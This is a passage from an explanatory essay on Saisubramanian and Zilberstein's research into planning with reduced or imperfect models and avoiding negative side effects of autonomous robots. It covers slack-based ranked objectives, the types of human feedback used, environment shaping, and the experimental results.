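Saisubramanian and Zilberstein also write that side effects fell as model fidelity rose. Most of the results show this, but on Sailing-40(C) and Sailing-40(M) the two-outcome model (M02) had more side effects than the one-outcome model (MLOD). They do not discuss these cases. One possible reason is that M02 may leave out the most likely outcome, which MLOD keeps. This could happen if M02 keeps the two outcomes that look best by a rough estimate of remaining cost, as a similar rule in the 2018 paper did. Another possible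 reason is that if a model adds a harmless delay to one route, the agent may switch to a route whose dangerous outcome is still missing from the model.

The next table shows cost and planning time for the same problems. Added cost is the percentage above the optimum, and time saved is relative to solving the full model, with replanning included.

| Problem | Added cost: 0/1 model | M02 | MLOD | Time saved: 0/1 model | M02 | MLOD |
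|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EV-RF-1 | 7.04% | 48.42% | 28.17% | 21.47% | 15.96% | 31.03% |
| EV-RF-4 | 11.11% | 26.85% | 32.29% | 46.06% | 29.05% | 55.56% |
| Racetrack-Square-3 | 0.26% | 22.45% | 24.69% | 99.59% | 99.45% | 99.73% |
| Racetrack-Ring-5 | 17.17% | 30.45% | 58.25% | 94.35% | 82.91% | 99.55% |
| Racetrack-Ring-6 | 8.30% | 6.41% | 30.62% | 92.07% | 66.05% | 99.26% |
| Sailing-20(C) | 7.11% | 31.83% | 76.79% | 85.72% | 49.68% | 92.86% |
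| Sailing-40(C) | 2.85% | 19.52% | 63.34% | 71.66% | 62.21% | 75.91% |
| Sailing-20(M) | 1.63% | 79.62% | 73.81% | 93.25% | 39.56% | 99.84% |
| Sailing-40(M) | 3.08% | 37.75% | 65.64% | 85.01% | 88.86% | 94.56% |

The cost results are the strongest evidence. The 0/1 model had the lowest cost in fifteen of the sixteen problems, and M02 beat it only on Racetrack-Ring-6. The 0/1 model had a lower cost even on the two tracks where M02 had fewer side effects. It was also faster than M02 in twelve problems, which suggests that a planner gains more from full detail in a few places than from a little detail everywhere.

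The claim that the method keeps the speed of reduced models is less well supported. Savings in the charging problem were only 21% to 46%, so planning still took more than half as long as with the full model. Percentage savings also make large differences between methods look small. On Sailing-20(M), MLOD took 0.16% of the full model's planning time and the 0/1 model took 6.75%, which is about 42 times as long but still about 15 times faster than solving the full model. On Racetrack-Square-5 and Sailing-80(M), the 0/1 model was slightly faster than MLOD, perhaps because it had to replan less often. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein do not say whether the times include generating and solving the thirty samples.

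Some useful comparisons are missing. A 0/1 model that used full detail in the same number of randomly chosen states would have shown how much the reachability estimate contributes. Tests at several thresholds would have shown how quickly side effects fall as planning time grows. Pineda and Zilberstein's reduced models with one allowed exception would have been a stronger baseline than M02, because they give the agent a planned action after the first exception, wherever it happens.

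### Who names the risks

The method can restore only outcomes that the full model contains, so it cannot restore sliding if the sidewalk robot's designers never included it. It also depends on the full model's probabilities being correct. If the model puts the chance of a slide at high speed at 0.05 per step instead of the true 0.1, the estimated chance of a slide passes 0.25 after six steps instead of three. The real chance after six steps is 47%.

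The approach also relies on a person to identify risky states. This is reasonable for intersections, which are easy to describe and which every driver knows are bad places to stop. It is harder in a new environment, where people may not learn that a place is dangerous until something goes wrong. The count of side effects also omits any hazard that person missed, because it includes only states that someone has marked as risky.

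Saisubramanian and Zilberstein saw this as the main work ahead and proposed two ways to find risks automatically. A program could generate samples and learn to recognise risky states from them, using regression or decision stumps, which are rules that test a single feature. Or it could learn from a few human demonstrations which states and features make replanning risky. They also planned a classifier to separate harmful side effects from harmless ones. All three methods need evidence of harm to learn from, and demonstrations by careful people may contain few examples of danger.

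According to UMass Amherst, Justin Svegliato, Saisubramanian and colleagues in Zilberstein's group built a system in 2022 that runs several safety processes alongside the main task. Each process watches for one specified concern, and another component resolves conflicts between their recommendations. They tested the system in a simulation of a planetary rover. This approach moves some of the protection from planning to execution, but people still have to specify the concerns. Sadegh Rabiee and colleagues, also working with Zilberstein, removed that requirement for failures caused by perception errors. Their robots learned to predict these failures without a predefined list of failure types, and the researchers tested the method both in simulation and on real robots.

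An agent can also ask for help while it acts. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) presents an algorithm that lets an agent consult a mentor in environments where one mistake may be catastrophic. The share of steps on which it asks falls towards zero over time. The proof assumes that knowledge gained in one situation carries over to similar ones. No one has to list the hazards beforehand, but a mentor has to be available, and the agent has to ask early enough, because a car in the middle of an intersection can't wait for an answer or a new plan.

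## From ignored outcomes to missing knowledge, 2019 to 2026

In the reduced-model papers, the planner always has a complete model and can use it to restore any outcome that a simplification dropped. In 2019, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein rejected using the full model throughout only because doing so would defeat the purpose of simplifying.

From 2020, Saisubramanian worked mostly on problems without such a reserve. Her standard example is a robot that pushes a box across a room as quickly as possible. The designers gave it an accurate model of the task but overlooked the rug, so it takes the shortest route and dirties the rug. The model has no extra penalty for pushing the box across the rug instead of bare floor, so even a perfect planner with unlimited computing time would pick the same route.

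A reduced model distorts the transition probabilities, whereas the model in *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models* (2020) lacks only a penalty for the harm. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and a new co-author, Ece Kamar, who worked at Microsoft Research, assume that the best policy for the task in the model is also the best one in reality.

### Uncertain goals

A model that lacks a fact but lists the possible answers falls between these two cases. In *Planning in Stochastic Environments with Goal Uncertainty* (2018), Saisubramanian, Wray and colleagues consider a rescue robot that has a map of a building but knows only where victims might be. The robot starts with a belief, which gives a probability to each possible set of true locations, and updates it as it visits the possible locations. Each observation either reveals whether a victim is at a location or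 provides no information, so the robot can reach only a finite number of beliefs, whereas noisy hints everywhere could lead to infinitely many. The researchers could therefore treat each combination of a position and a belief as one state, which makes the problem an ordinary SSP.

For $n$ candidate locations there are $2^n - 1$ possible sets of goals, so the new SSP grows quickly with $n$. To save time, the researchers applied determinization to the goal. The robot treats the most likely or the nearest candidate as the goal, and replans if it finds nothing there. In a simulated rover problem with nine candidates, the optimal solver LAO\* took 833 seconds. Planning for the nearest candidate took less than half a second, but the solution's cost was 43% higher. In a rescue problem with six candidates, the same shortcut cut planning time from 267 to 20 seconds and raised the cost by only 2%.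 The researchers also tested the model on a real robot with four candidate locations, where different initial beliefs led to different paths.

The rescue robot can resolve its uncertainty by going to look, but the box-pushing robot could cross the rug repeatedly without learning that anyone minds.

### Learning a penalty

In *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (2020), Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein proposed that an agent learn the missing cost after deployment. The paper won a distinguished paper award at the AI conference IJCAI. The fullest account of the method is in a later journal article, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (2022), by Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein. It has three steps:

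1. The agent collects data on harmful actions, either from a person or by trying actions itself.
2. It learns a function $R_N(s,a)$ that predicts the penalty for taking action $a$ in state $s$, including states for which it has no data.
3. It computes a new policy with two objectives, the original task and the learned penalty.

The researchers ranked the task above the penalty instead of combining the two in a weighted sum, partly because the two objectives may have different units, such as the time taken to push a box and the cost of cleaning a rug. A weighted sum also needs careful tuning and may not guarantee good performance on the task. The ranking makes the method unsuitable for safety-critical harm, where avoiding the harm should come first.

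A strict ranking would leave the agent little room, because every policy that is optimal for the task may cross the rug. The method therefore allows a limited loss on the task, called the slack and written $\delta$. In terms of costs, the agent solves

$$\min_{\pi} V_N^{\pi}(s_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_1^{\pi}(s_0) - V_1^*(s_0) \le \delta$$

Here $V_N^{\pi}(s_0)$ is the expected total penalty under policy $\pi$ from the start state, $V_1^{\pi}(s_0)$ is the expected cost of the task under that policy, and $V_1^*(s_0)$ is the lowest possible cost of the task.

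In one of the test problems, a car incurs a travel penalty of 1 for each grid cell it crosses at high speed and 2 for each cell at low speed. Driving fast through a puddle also incurs a splash penalty of 10 if a pedestrian is nearby and 5 otherwise. Suppose the only road has ten cells and three puddles, one of them next to a pedestrian.

| Slack | What the car does | Task cost | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
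| 0 | drives fast throughout | 10 | 20 |
| 1 | slows down beside the pedestrian | 11 | 10 |
| 2 | also slows down at one other puddle | 12 | 5 |
| 3 | slows down at all three puddles | 13 | 0 |
| 5 | slows down at all three puddles | 13 | 0 |

With a slack of 5, the car may spend up to 15, but it spends no more than 13 because the method breaks ties in favour of the task.

Once the agent knows which actions cause harm, it can calculate the smallest slack that avoids all of it. It solves the task normally, solves it again with every harmful action disabled, and takes the difference in cost, which is 3 in the example. If the second problem has no solution, the harm is unavoidable and a person has to set the slack. A person can also override a calculated slack that seems too high. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that the agent will use all the slack it has, even for a very small reduction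 in harm.

The 2022 article describes a rule for enforcing the limit, taken from earlier work on ranked objectives by Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib. In each state, the rule allows an action only if its expected task cost is at most $\eta = (1-\gamma)\delta$ above that of the best action, where the discount factor $\gamma$ gives later costs less weight. Even if the agent incurs the full $\eta$ of extra cost at every step, the discounted total is $\eta(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\cdots) = \delta$, so the limit holds.

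The rule is very cautious. The experiments used $\gamma = 0.95$, so a slack of 3 gives $\eta = 0.15$. Slowing down adds 1 to the cost of driving fast, so the rule would forbid it at every puddle, even though the whole trip would stay within the limit. The rule would allow slowing down only if the slack were 20 or more. In the experiments, penalties tended to fall as slack rose, even at slack values of only a few units, so the planner probably applied a looser test.

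People seem willing to accept some loss of this kind. Drivers, for example, take longer routes to avoid bad roads. *Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, 2021) describes a survey about a robot vacuum that sprays water on walls and a self-driving car that gives a bumpy ride, with 183 valid responses for each. Participants were generally willing to tolerate mild side effects and to accept a less efficient system that avoided them, especially for the car.

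### How feedback biases the agent

The quality of the learned penalty depends on how the agent obtains its data. Of the methods Saisubramanian and colleagues compared, only random queries and exploration give exact penalties. With the other methods, the agent assigns zero to acceptable actions and one fixed value to the rest.

| Feedback | What the agent learns from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
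| Random queries | exact penalties for randomly chosen actions and states | people can rarely give exact figures |
| Strict approval | a person rejects every harmful action | mild and severe harm look the same |
| Lenient approval | a person rejects only severely harmful actions | the agent never learns about mild harm |
| Corrections | a person watches and replaces unacceptable actions | needs constant supervision, and all other actions in that state count as harmful |
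| Demonstrations | a person performs the whole task | any difference from the agent's own policy counts as harm, and unvisited states provide no data |
| Exploration | the agent tries actions and receives penalties | may be unsafe outside a simulator |

The researchers tested these methods on the puddle problem and on a box-pushing problem where the harm depended on the surface under the box. Each problem had five instances on a 15 by 15 grid, and the results were averages over 100 trials. When the harm was avoidable, corrections needed the least data. Random queries and strict approval reduced the penalty substantially with 500 samples. Lenient approval did worse because it left mild harm in place. Demonstrations were better than no feedback, but adding more did not always help.

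Exploration covered the smallest part of the state space because the agent stayed close to its usual route. It still worked well, since those are the states where the agent needs to know about harm.

Strict approval did worse in box-pushing problems where every route caused some harm. If the robot has to cross either a mildly or a severely sensitive surface, a method that penalizes both equally gives it no reason to choose the milder one. For these problems, the researchers set the slack at 15% of the expected task cost.

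They also compared their method with one that subtracts a weighted penalty for disturbing the environment from the task reward. The penalty method performed poorly when it learned penalties from random queries, but with perfect information it sometimes matched an ideal agent. The researchers had to adapt this method to their setting, so the comparison is weak evidence against the original version.

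In all these tests, the agent's description of a state already included the surface type, or the puddles and pedestrians, although the task did not require them, so the agent only had to learn how much they mattered. When the researchers removed these features, the agent learned less well.

Suppose, for example, that a quarter of the pushes in the data cross a rug, with a penalty of 10, and the rest cross bare floor, with no penalty. If the agent's state description includes only whether it is pushing the box, its best prediction for every push is the average penalty, 2.5. A detour around the rug takes more pushes, so it looks more harmful than the direct route. The method can supply missing penalties only for differences that the agent's model can already represent.

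### Causes of side effects and changes to the surroundings

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, a 2020 overview by Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, places this work in a wider field. It gives three reasons why an agent may not know about its side effects: they are hard to foresee, the environment may differ from the one used in testing, and preferences vary between people and cultures. In South Korea, for example, a robot vacuum caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor. The overview classifies side effects by seven properties, up from four in the 2019 paper. The additions include how often the harm occurs and whether it stops the agent from completing its task. The overview also introduces a public collection of real cases.

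In *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021), Saisubramanian and Zilberstein propose that people change the robot's surroundings rather than its model. A person watches sample runs and picks the change with the greatest benefit, measured as the reduction in penalty minus the cost of the change. If dirtying a rug has a penalty of 5, a protective sheet that costs 1.2 is a better choice than removing the rug for 2.4. The robot then replans, and the change stays only if the harm falls and the task cost remains within the allowed slack. This works even if no route can avoid the rug. In the 2022 box-pushing experiments, a simulated designer with 24 possible changes needed at most five sample runs to find one that prevented the harm. But the method requires someone who controls the surroundings and can predict the robot's behaviour from a few runs.

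### How the two lines of work connect

Oregon State University lists Saisubramanian's completed dissertation as *Reliable Decision-Making with Imprecise Models*. She finished her doctorate in September 2021, according to the biography for a talk at the university. Her 2019 thesis plan centred on known risks, while the final title emphasises the model. "Imprecise" can describe both a model simplified for speed and one with unnoticed gaps.

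In the abstract of the talk, Saisubramanian named imprecise models as one cause of unreliable behaviour. She wrote that an open-world environment generally can't be described perfectly, however much effort and data go into it. If so, an agent can't rely on a full model to fill the gaps in a reduced one.

Her papers contain some direct evidence that the first line led to the second. In 2019, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein wrote that their framework could extend to other kinds of side effects. They also planned to learn risks through regression or from human demonstrations, and the 2020 method uses both. The 2020 paper on imperfect models cites her work on reduced models in its first sentence, as an example of planning with an imperfect model. Its formal definition describes the agent's model as "simplified". The 2020 overview lists computational complexity among the reasons why models omit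 relevant details. Saisubramanian thus treated deliberate simplification as one source of a broader problem.

These statements support a weaker connection than the order of the papers suggests. The 2020 method does not select outcomes, combine reduced models or estimate how likely the agent is to reach a risky state. Its ranking of objectives comes from earlier work by Wray and others. The opening sentence that cites the reduced-model work also cites a 2018 paper by Kamar and others on blind spots in reinforcement learning, so Kamar brought related research to the collaboration. The overview compares seven approaches to side effects but leaves out the 2019 method. The reduced-model work probably helped lead Saisubramanian to the new question, but most of the tools for answering it came from other research.

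### Agents that assess their own models

The 2022 article ends with several open problems, and Saisubramanian's later papers address some of them. The original method handles only harm that follows immediately from a single action. A 2023 paper on her publication list deals with harm that depends on a sequence of actions. A 2024 workshop paper is about choosing between types of feedback.

*Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (2024), by Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, extends the slack method to harm that arises when several agents interact. The agents learn from human feedback and stay close to their best performance on the assigned tasks. In two test domains, they avoided side effects better when they coordinated.

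Two 2025 papers, both with Pulkit Rustagi, continue in this direction. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* lets the ranking of objectives depend on the context, so the task need not always come first. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* addresses a question from the 2020 overview about which agent should change its behaviour when several cause harm together.

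In June 2026, Oregon State University's *Sandhya Saisubramanian receives NSF CAREER award* announced a five-year project funded by the US National Science Foundation on what Saisubramanian calls introspective autonomy. Agents would assess whether their models are adequate and decide what further information to seek, when and how. The project keeps the ranked objectives, slack and environment shaping from her earlier work. For example, a robot vacuum might leave a strip of floor dirty to avoid splashing a wall, or replan after someone covers a rug.

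It is hard for an agent to notice a gap in a model that is its only description of the world. The 2022 experiments suggest that if the same action is sometimes harmful and sometimes harmless in what looks like the same state, the description of the state may lack a feature, such as the surface type. But conflicting feedback can also come from people who disagree or make mistakes, and an agent that receives no feedback doesn't get this clue. Saisubramanian had already worked on identifying missing features in a 2021 workshop paper with Minori Narita and others.

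The team plans to test its methods on a wheeled robot that will travel the university's streets and sidewalks and on a robotic arm that will stack blocks and wipe kitchen counters. The robots will have to distinguish temporary changes, such as a road closure, from permanent ones. They will also have to distinguish useful feedback from personal habits, a problem that already affected learning from demonstrations. Saisubramanian gives the example of a person who needs a morning coffee to work well, from whom a robot should not learn that every task begins with coffee.
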